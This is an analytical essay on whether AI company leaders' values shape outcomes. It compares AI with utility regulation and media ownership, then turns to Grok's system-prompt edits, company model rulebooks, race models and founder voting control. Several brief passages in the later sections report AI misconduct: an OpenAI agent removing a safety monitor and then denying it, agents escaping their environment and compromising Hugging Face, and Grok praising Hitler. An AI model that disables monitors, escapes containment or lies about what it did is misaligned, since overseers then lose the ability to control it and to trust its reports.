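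Dave Yost, Ohio's attorney general at the time of the new indictment, said that "two scheming executives" had hijacked FirstEnergy. If so, their values mattered a great deal. But other executives might have done the same, since FirstEnergy was not the first utility to seek a regulator's or legislator's favour. In 1926 Insull gave more than $100,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who then chaired the commission that regulated Insull's companies in Illinois. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. In 2020 Commonwealth Edison, Insull's old company, agreed to pay $200 million to resolve a federal investigation into its efforts to influence the speaker of the Illinois House.

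The formula itself creates part of the motive. For the utility in the example, raising the allowed return from 10% to 11% is worth $10 million a year, and few management improvements are worth as much for as long. Most utility executives lobby for such gains legally. How far an executive will go beyond legal lobbying depends partly on conscience, and the formula does not limit it. Criminal law does, but in Ohio it was enforced only after the bill had passed.

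### Could a formula work for frontier AI?

The formula suits electricity partly because the product hardly changes. A megawatt-hour did the same work in 1990 as in 1920, so a commission could set a price per unit and leave it in place for years. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the new one may do things the old one could not. A commission could still set a price for access. It could also require the company to serve everyone on equal terms, as a utility must within its territory, which would limit a leader's freedom to choose customers. But setting a price would not settle what the model should refuse to do or whether the company should release it.

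Utilities' costs are also fairly easy to check. A commission can compare companies' coal bills and inspect their power stations. A regulator could count an AI company's spending on chips, electricity and salaries just as easily, but would struggle to judge whether a failed training run was a reasonable expense or a waste. The AI harms that worry people most would not appear in the accounts. The Averch–Johnson incentive would be another problem. If a regulator allowed AI companies a generous return on their data centres, every leader would have a reason to build more of them, including one who wanted to slow down.

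The remaining feature is the local monopoly. FirstEnergy cannot move its wires out of Ohio, and most of its customers cannot get power through another company's wires. This gives a state commission strong leverage over the company, which also has an exclusive territory to lose. Frontier AI companies compete with one another and sell across borders from data centres in many places, so no single state has comparable leverage over them. Their customers can often switch, which also weakens the case for controlling prices. This could change if economies of scale leave only one or two firms, as Barnett conceded they might. A national government might then offer an AI company something like Insull's bargain, but it would have to regulate much more than the price.

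## Newspapers and broadcasting: rules that stop at content

In the news business, an owner's opinions can become part of the product, whereas a power company's customers get the same electricity whatever its chief executive thinks about politics. The media are therefore a good test of reach, the condition that rules cover the choices on which leaders differ. No regulator could have stopped Henry Ford from printing antisemitism in the *Dearborn Independent*. He closed the paper in 1927, after a lawyer it had attacked sued him for libel.

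### Licences, ownership limits and the Fairness Doctrine

Two radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so since 1927 nobody has been allowed to broadcast in the United States without a federal licence. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants and renews licences if it finds that doing so serves the "public interest". The same Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes, so the agency must apply this vague standard without controlling what broadcasters say.

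Ownership limits partly avoid this conflict, because they restrict how many outlets a company may own and leave the content to the owner. The FCC has long limited how many stations one company may hold, and in 1975 it banned anyone from acquiring both a daily newspaper and a station in the same area. In 2004 Congress barred any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39% of households nationwide. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) quotes the FCC's reasoning that an outlet's viewpoint tends to follow its ownership, so more owners should mean more viewpoints. The FCC thus assumed that owners' values matter and tried to limit how many people each owner could influence.

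The FCC has since relaxed some of these limits. It voted in 2017 to drop the newspaper rule, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2021. Political Science Now's *Can Local News Prevent the Nationalization of Politics?* describes other changes that let large companies own more of the television market and ended the requirement that a station keep a studio in the community it served.

The Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC adopted in 1949, did restrict content. Stations had to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing sides a reasonable chance to be heard. If a station's owner broadcast ten editorials against a new dam, the station also had to air the case for it, but the owner could choose the speaker and the format, and the two sides did not need equal time. An owner who favoured the dam would still have aired different programmes, though the doctrine made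 the difference smaller.

The FCC was slow to punish stations even in extreme cases. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, kept supporters of civil rights off the air although nearly half the people in its area were Black. A church group challenged its licence in 1964, but the FCC renewed it twice before a federal appeals court took it away in 1969.

In 1987 the FCC abolished the fairness doctrine, arguing that stations avoided controversial subjects for fear of complaints. Earlier that year, Congress had passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. A separate law still requires stations to treat rival election candidates equally.

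### Why newspapers escaped these duties

In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so a station licensed to use one had no right to keep everyone else off it. He wrote that the rights of viewers and listeners came first.

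Five years later the Court considered a very similar duty for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. A 1913 Florida law entitled candidates to a free printed reply. Tornillo argued that starting a newspaper had become so expensive that a few owners controlled public debate. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out this argument at length, but in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court unanimously struck down the law. Burger wrote that the government may not take over editorial judgement about what to print. He also thought editors who had to print replies might avoid controversy. The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*.

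A few owners dominated the debate in both cases. The legal difference was that the government had allotted the broadcast frequencies, while high costs kept new newspapers out. That distinction has looked weaker since cable and the internet gave people many other ways to reach an audience. In the Hoover Institution's *The Process Is The Punishment* (August 2026), three law professors discussed whether the Supreme Court might reconsider the special rules for broadcasters.

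### Do readers or owners decide the slant?

Even if the law leaves owners free, their politics would matter little if audiences abandoned any outlet whose politics differed from their own. This is Barnett's market argument applied to news. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested it on 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74% of American daily circulation.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked 1,000 phrases that one party favoured and counted them in each newspaper's articles, leaving out opinion pieces where they could. A newspaper scored as right-leaning if its language resembled that of congressional Republicans.

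Among newspapers in the same state, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner tended to have a similar slant, with a correlation of 0.29, but this was mostly because chains buy newspapers in similar places. The correlation fell to 0.09 once Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for the state and for how local people voted. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

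The results also suggest why owners would follow their readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate, imprecisely, that a newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant. Slant remained linked to readers' politics when Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted local politics from church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect. This suggests the link doesn't arise just because newspapers shape their readers' politics. Still, about three-quarters of the variation in slant was associated with neither readers' politics nor ownership.

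Ownership made a clearer difference in local television. On 1 September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a chain with a conservative reputation, bought Bonten, a smaller chain with ten stations that had their own news programmes. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, analysed 7.4 million transcript segments from 743 stations, recorded from June to December that year. They compared the ten stations with their local competitors before and after the sale to separate Sinclair's effect from that of news events such as a hurricane or a scandal in Washington, which should have affected the coverage of both groups.

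After the sale, the share of time spent on national politics rose by about 1.7 percentage points at the purchased stations and fell by about 1.3 points at their competitors. Martin and McCrain attributed the 3-point difference to Sinclair. This difference is about a quarter of the average station's national coverage, and much of it came at the expense of local politics. The purchased stations also moved right by about one standard deviation relative to their competitors.

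The estimates imply that this relative shift came from the competitors moving left that autumn while the purchased stations stayed roughly where they were. The finding therefore assumes that the purchased stations would have moved left too if Sinclair had not bought them. That assumption is reasonable because the two groups had followed similar trends over the summer, but it rests on seven months of data from seven mostly small markets.

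Viewers do not seem to have wanted the change. The purchased stations did not gain viewers, and stations that Sinclair already owned drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors.

These two studies can both be right. A share of variance is an average over all owners, most of whom may have little wish to slant the news. If 5 outlets out of 100 belong to an owner who moves their coverage one standard deviation to the right, while the other 95 follow their audiences, the owner accounts for 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%, of the variance in slant. That is close to Gentzkow and Shapiro's 4%, yet the owner has changed the news at those five outlets about as much as Sinclair did.

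Audiences may also have less control over television news than over newspapers. People watch local news for the weather, crime and sport as well as politics, and Martin and McCrain suggest that they therefore react less when its political coverage changes. Newspapers cover all of these subjects too, so this can't fully explain the difference.

Sinclair's effect also came only partly from its owners' values. Showing one national segment on every station costs a chain much less than having reporters in each town. Sinclair increased coverage of President Trump's scandals about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which looks more like saving money than helping Trump. Another chain might well have made the same switch to national news. But cost does not explain why the coverage leaned right, since a left-leaning segment would have been just as cheap to distribute. Sinclair also required its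 stations to air commentary by Boris Epshteyn, who had worked in Trump's White House. The owners' values therefore probably mattered more to the slant than to the loss of local news.

### Fox News and votes

Slant matters more if it changes people's minds. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the spread of the conservative Fox News Channel, which launched in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies in about 20% of American towns carried it. Once DellaVigna and Kaplan accounted for differences such as demographics, which towns got the channel appeared to be largely a matter of chance, so they could compare towns with and without it almost as in a randomized experiment.

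In voting data from 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more from 1996 to 2000 in towns that received Fox News than in towns that didn't. This is a small effect, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

The study shows that the channel affected votes, but not that its founders' values were decisive. Many conservatives wanted a channel like Fox, and if Rupert Murdoch had not launched one, someone else might have later. But a delay of a few years could have changed the result of the 2000 election.

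### Jeff Bezos and *The Washington Post*

Gentzkow and Shapiro warned that owners may still influence coverage of subjects in which they have a strong interest. They cited a study that found newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. Their measure also left out most opinion writing, where Jeff Bezos has intervened most openly at *The Washington Post*.

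Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the *Washington Post* in 2013. Eleven days before the 2024 election, the *Post* announced that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates. Its editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, but Bezos decided against publishing one. About 250,000 subscribers, roughly a tenth of the total, cancelled. In February 2025 Bezos announced that the opinion section would defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned.

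Customers can enforce a rule on an owner only if the owner minds losing them. An ordinary publisher might have had to back down after losing a tenth of its subscribers, but Bezos had a fortune of more than $200 billion and did not need the newspaper's profits.

Critics suspected that Bezos wanted to protect Amazon and his rocket company, Blue Origin, which both do business with the federal government. Bezos denied this and argued that endorsements make newspapers look biased. The *Post* had endorsed Democrats under Bezos in 2016 and 2020, so the owner's identity alone does not explain the change. But the staff had been ready to publish an endorsement, and many other owners would probably have let them.

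### The government and ABC's licences

Rules on content can also let politicians pressure broadcasters. In the 1960s, Democratic officials encouraged Fairness Doctrine complaints against right-wing radio stations, as the journalist Fred Friendly later reported. Cook had worked with those officials. The doctrine is gone, but the FCC still decides whether a station serves the public interest.

In April 2026 President Trump told ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who had joked about him and the first lady. A day later the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply to renew their licences by 28 May (Bloomberg Government, *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap*, 2026). None of the renewals was due before 2028 (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). The FCC had not demanded an early renewal for more than half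 a century.

Officially, the FCC was investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, amounted to illegal discrimination. But Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr also meant to examine whether the stations served the public interest, a standard he thinks rules out programming biased against the president. In its August complaint against the FCC, ABC (2026) quotes Carr as telling an interviewer, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

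On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early licence review of ABC while the lawsuit continues. AliKhan wrote that it was "not a close case", and that the risk of losing a licence was enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking. AliKhan refused a broader order against informal pressure because ABC had not specified what other threats it expected (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The FCC called the ruling wrong and expects to win the case.

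The FCC could not have taken the licences quickly even without this ruling. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, pointed out in *FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail* (2026) that revoking a licence could take years and the broadcaster could challenge the decision in court. But a long review also punishes the broadcaster, and TechFreedom warned in its *Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) that the process could discourage speech indefinitely. A small station that can't afford years of litigation, as Disney can, might drop the comedian instead.

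### Is a model's output protected speech?

An AI company's leader influences what its models tell people, somewhat as a newspaper's owner influences what it prints. In September 2026 the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held a panel on how the First Amendment applies to AI. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that developers make expressive decisions when they choose a model's training data, its sense of humour and how firmly it disagrees with users. He had already argued in *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) that AI output is speech and not conduct. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of the developers' choices are expressive but many are not. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that robots have no First Amendment rights but their users have a right to receive information.

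If Barthold is right, AI companies look more like the *Miami Herald* than the station in Red Lion, and a Fairness Doctrine requiring AI models to present opposing views would probably be unconstitutional. The government does not limit the number of AI developers the way it limits the number of broadcasters. High costs keep most competitors out, but the Court did not accept high costs as a reason to regulate newspapers' content.

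The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Some lower courts have been more sceptical. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled in a Florida case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected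 By The First Amendment* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, the court held that the Constitution protects blocking speech but not recommending it. It is unclear how this would apply to a model, which writes its own answers.

Other cases may test the question more directly. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University has asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, condemn such tools but think the law is far too broad to be constitutional.

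Users may also be less likely to notice a slant in an AI model than in a newspaper. Anyone can buy a newspaper and criticise its front page, but a model gives different answers to different people in private. Researchers can put the same questions to several models, as they have done with xAI's Grok and its competitors, but most customers won't. People also choose a model largely for its usefulness at work. A programmer might tolerate political answers they dislike from the model that writes the best code, much as Sinclair's viewers may have kept watching for the weather forecasts. Barnett's market pressure is therefore likely to be weaker on a model's politics than on its price or reliability.

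On the other hand, AI models increasingly do things that no newspaper does. Ruane asked what the First Amendment has to do with an AI agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. The answer is probably very little, since the Constitution does not protect a fraudulent purchase just because someone placed the order in words. Legislators should also have more freedom to require security tests, or to restrict models that can break into computer networks, than to regulate political opinions. Companies may still object that some of these rules restrict speech. But as models shift from talking to people toward acting for them, ordinary law should cover more of the choices that AI leaders make.

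## How much AI company leaders differ

The freedom the law leaves AI leaders matters to the argument only if different leaders would use it differently. Comparing what the companies do gives some imperfect evidence of this, because the companies also differ in their staff, customers and technology. The most useful cases are those where a leader complained about something and the company then changed it.

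### Musk and Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions from users of X, Musk's social network. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, which Musk has long worried about.

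A company can make changes like this quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the Times tested the effect of xAI's edits. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect, and under that prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violence.

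Musk could change what Grok told people, though not very precisely. By 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences*, 2025).

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This comparison is unusually informative because it removes xAI's political edits and leaves the rest of the company's work in place. Another owner might have wanted a conservative chatbot too, since X has many conservative users. But Musk's own complaints came shortly before some of the edits, so his preferences are the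 likelier explanation.

People other than the leader can also put political views into a model. In May 2025 an xAI employee acting alone added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. Weak internal controls had let the employee make the change.

In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched for Musk's stance and answered "Israel". When Willison asked which side *one should* support, Grok consulted a range of sources and gave arguments for both sides. The system prompt contained no instruction to follow Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had information about who owned xAI and based its answers on the owner's opinions. xAI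 gave a similar explanation and added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. If that explanation is right, a leader's opinions can influence a model even when nobody intends it.

Public outrage somewhat limited Musk's discretion. In early July, while instructed to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, but on 15 July it restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

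### Do models share their makers' ideology?

Grok might be an exception. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from companies in several countries. Because models answer political questionnaires inconsistently, the study instead asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, without mentioning politics or opinions. In a new conversation, the same model then judged whether the writer of each description seemed to view the person positively or negatively. The study repeated this in up to six languages and averaged the ratings across 61 labels, such as support for the European Union or for free markets.

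A dimension running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in the models' ratings. The language of the question and the company's home region both affected the ratings. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did.

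Among American models, Google's and xAI's were furthest apart. Google's gave more favourable ratings to people associated with equality and sustainability, while xAI's favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's. Political differences between leaders such as Hassabis and Musk are a poor explanation for this grouping, because Altman and Musk are bitter opponents whose companies' models were similar.

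Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, partly because companies disclose too little about how they build models. The version of Grok they tested, 1.5, predates the edits of 2025. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so generous grading could be mistaken for generous writing. The study supports the claim that models reflect the place and company they come from, but it is weak evidence about individual leaders. As with newspaper owners, a weak overall pattern could hide a large effect at one company, such as xAI.

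### The rulebooks companies write

Leaders have more reason to care about how a model treats instructions, since this affects everything it does. Three companies have published documents about this. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026, Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. All three companies want people to be able to correct or shut down a model.

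AI company leaders disagree about whether a model should act on its own ethical views. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation. In the earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, which it does not want models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone.

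The October version keeps this approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI also removed sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, and contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution.

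In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic generally preferred cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. It wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even when they come from Anthropic, though Claude must not resist correction. The two approaches agree on easy cases, such as requests for help with murder. They are more likely to diverge when a request is legal but shabby, because Anthropic gives its model more room to object. The two leaders differ in a similar way over guardrails, where Altman is more willing to accept some harm for the sake of people's agency.

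The companies also disagree about whether a model could deserve moral consideration. Anthropic's constitution treats this as an open question and commits the company to taking Claude's possible welfare seriously. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). No law sets how much money a company should spend on a model's possible interests, so a new leader could change the amount.

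But these documents describe what companies want, and models often fall short. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before it updated the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Employees also do much of the work on these documents, so differences between them may reflect whom each company hired as well as who leads it.

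### Choices no law required

Decisions about release and access are better evidence of what leaders are willing to give up than published documents are, because they require larger sacrifices. Anthropic's limits on military use, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon, are one example. In April 2026, Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

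Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. A leader who cared just as much about safety but doubted the danger might therefore have sold the model at once. Restricting it probably affected the outcome, because customers could not easily have bought an equally capable model elsewhere. But the restriction did not last long. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

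OpenAI's pauses are harder to attribute to its leader. In August 2026 the company announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* connects this pause to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

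No law required either pause, and both delayed work in a very competitive market. But almost any leader might have paused after such an incident, if only to avoid lawsuits and find out what had gone wrong. Altman paused despite his tolerance for risk, which suggests that circumstances mattered more than his values here. A different leader might still have paused for longer, or tightened the containment before anything escaped.

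AI company leaders disagree most sharply about open weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and modify the model, and the company can never recall it. In July 2026 Zuckerberg argued that broad access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. A day earlier Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful open models, though he did not support a blanket ban. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes these as competing theories of danger. Zuckerberg worries more about concentrated power, while Amodei worries more about dangerous capabilities spreading faster than anyone can contain them.

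Their arguments match their companies' interests. Anthropic makes money by selling access to its models, while Meta makes most of its money from advertising and loses less by giving a model away. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. His values may not have changed much in a year, so the shift probably reflects more capable models or Meta's commercial position. Withholding a model also achieves less when a competitor publishes a similar one, as a Chinese developer did in July with Kimi K3, an open model close to the frontier.

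### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders argued about whether to hand authority to superintelligent AI, a choice none of them had yet faced. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Proponents reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

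Mills linked this view to Amodei's past remarks. In February Amodei had told an interviewer that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

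Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought that companies might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors. Axios stood by its report.

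The distinction between governing and completing tasks explains most of the remarks that Mills quoted, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anybody. It explains the passage about distributing resources less well, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

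The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). If he is right, companies with very different rhetoric are selling much the same automation, which supports the view that leaders' values hardly matter. All of these men had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had listed its shares only the week before, and politicians were already using the issue against the industry.

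### Does competition erase the differences?

Some people inside the companies think competition already overrides their leaders' caution. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he believed the company was trying its best.

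*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so both the pace and the risk rise. Above a critical number of firms, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner. The firms race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

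Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that two companies are racing. Winning is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong, and each company loses 500 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A winner that rushed causes a catastrophe 20% of the time, and a careful winner 10%. If both companies rush or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is careful, it wins 20% of the time.

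A company that rushes and wins has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20. Both companies would be better off if neither built AGI. But if one drops out and the other rushes, the company that dropped out can expect −100. Racing against a company that rushes has an expected value of −60, which is better than dropping out.

The table gives the first company's expected value, both as originally calculated and for a leader who counts a catastrophe as three times as bad.

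| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | Value if catastrophe costs 500 | Value if it costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush | 20% | −60 | −260 |
| Only the first company is careful | 18% | −72 | −252 |
| Only the second company is careful | 18% | −26 | −206 |
| Both are careful | 10% | −5 | −105 |

If the second company is rushing, an ordinary leader of the first will rush too, since −60 is better than −72. A leader who worries more about catastrophe will be careful, since −252 is better than −260. In Greenstein's terms, the actor matters, because the leader's values change the decision, but the act hardly does, because the risk falls only from 20% to 18%. Recklessness has a larger effect in this example, since one company that starts to rush when both are careful raises the risk from 10% to 18%.

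A cautious leader can achieve much more if the other company believes the caution is real. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, a company facing a careful competitor does better by being careful too. Its payoff is then −5 instead of −26, and the risk falls to 10% when both are careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can get its rivals to slow down. They suggest that this sort of pressure could explain why leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

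Their model also complicates the lesson of the Standard Oil case. Breaking up a dominant AI company could make the race more dangerous by adding competitors, and consolidation could sometimes make it safer. Nobody knows whether today's industry has more than the critical number of firms, because that depends on the size of the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about both.

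Other models differ on whether danger alone stops a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms can invest despite negative expected returns when the winner takes nearly everything. By contrast, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled two firms advancing towards a rising safety threshold and found that high risk rules out racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises their result, adds that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. A leader's caution may therefore have more effect where outsiders can check what each company has built.

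Competition for customers can restrain reckless leaders too. Businesses could buy a version of Grok without Musk's political instructions, probably because few companies want a chatbot that might insult their customers. But this pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm and can see where it came from. A business has much less reason to leave an AI company over careless training that endangers everyone, and may never find out that the training was careless.

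## Who inside an AI company can overrule its leader

A company's directors and employees are better placed than its customers to notice careless training. Their power to do anything about it depends on the fifth condition, replaceability. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which bought xAI in February 2026) have all changed this arrangement to give founders more control or investors less.

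### Ten votes a share

The most common alteration is to issue dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder keeps shares with more votes, typically ten. If the founder owns a fraction f of all the shares, and everyone else's carry one vote, the founder's fraction of the votes is

10f / (1 + 9f)

which reaches one half when f is 1/11, or 9.1%. In a company with 1,100 shares, the founder's 100 shares carry 1,000 votes, and the other 1,000 shares also carry 1,000. A founder with 101 of the ten-vote shares can outvote everybody else combined.

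Zuckerberg owns between 13% and 14% of Meta, but nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him 61% of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders. The directors cannot overrule him for long, because if they dismissed him, he could replace them with people who would reappoint him.

Shareholders can still sell their shares. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds, partly because investors disliked Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. Brad Gerstner of the investor Altimeter Capital published a letter asking him to limit that spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs that November, but the virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $17.7 billion in 2024. The falling share price pushed him to cut costs, but he kept the project he cared about.

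Musk has even more control of SpaceX, which makes Grok. A filing with the Federal Communications Commission from before the merger with xAI put him at about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The merger changed those figures, but he already controlled xAI too. At Tesla, where every share has one vote, he owned only about 13% in early 2024. He wrote that January that he wanted about 25% of the votes before making Tesla a leader in AI, which would give him influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned". By that standard, he has too much power over SpaceX.

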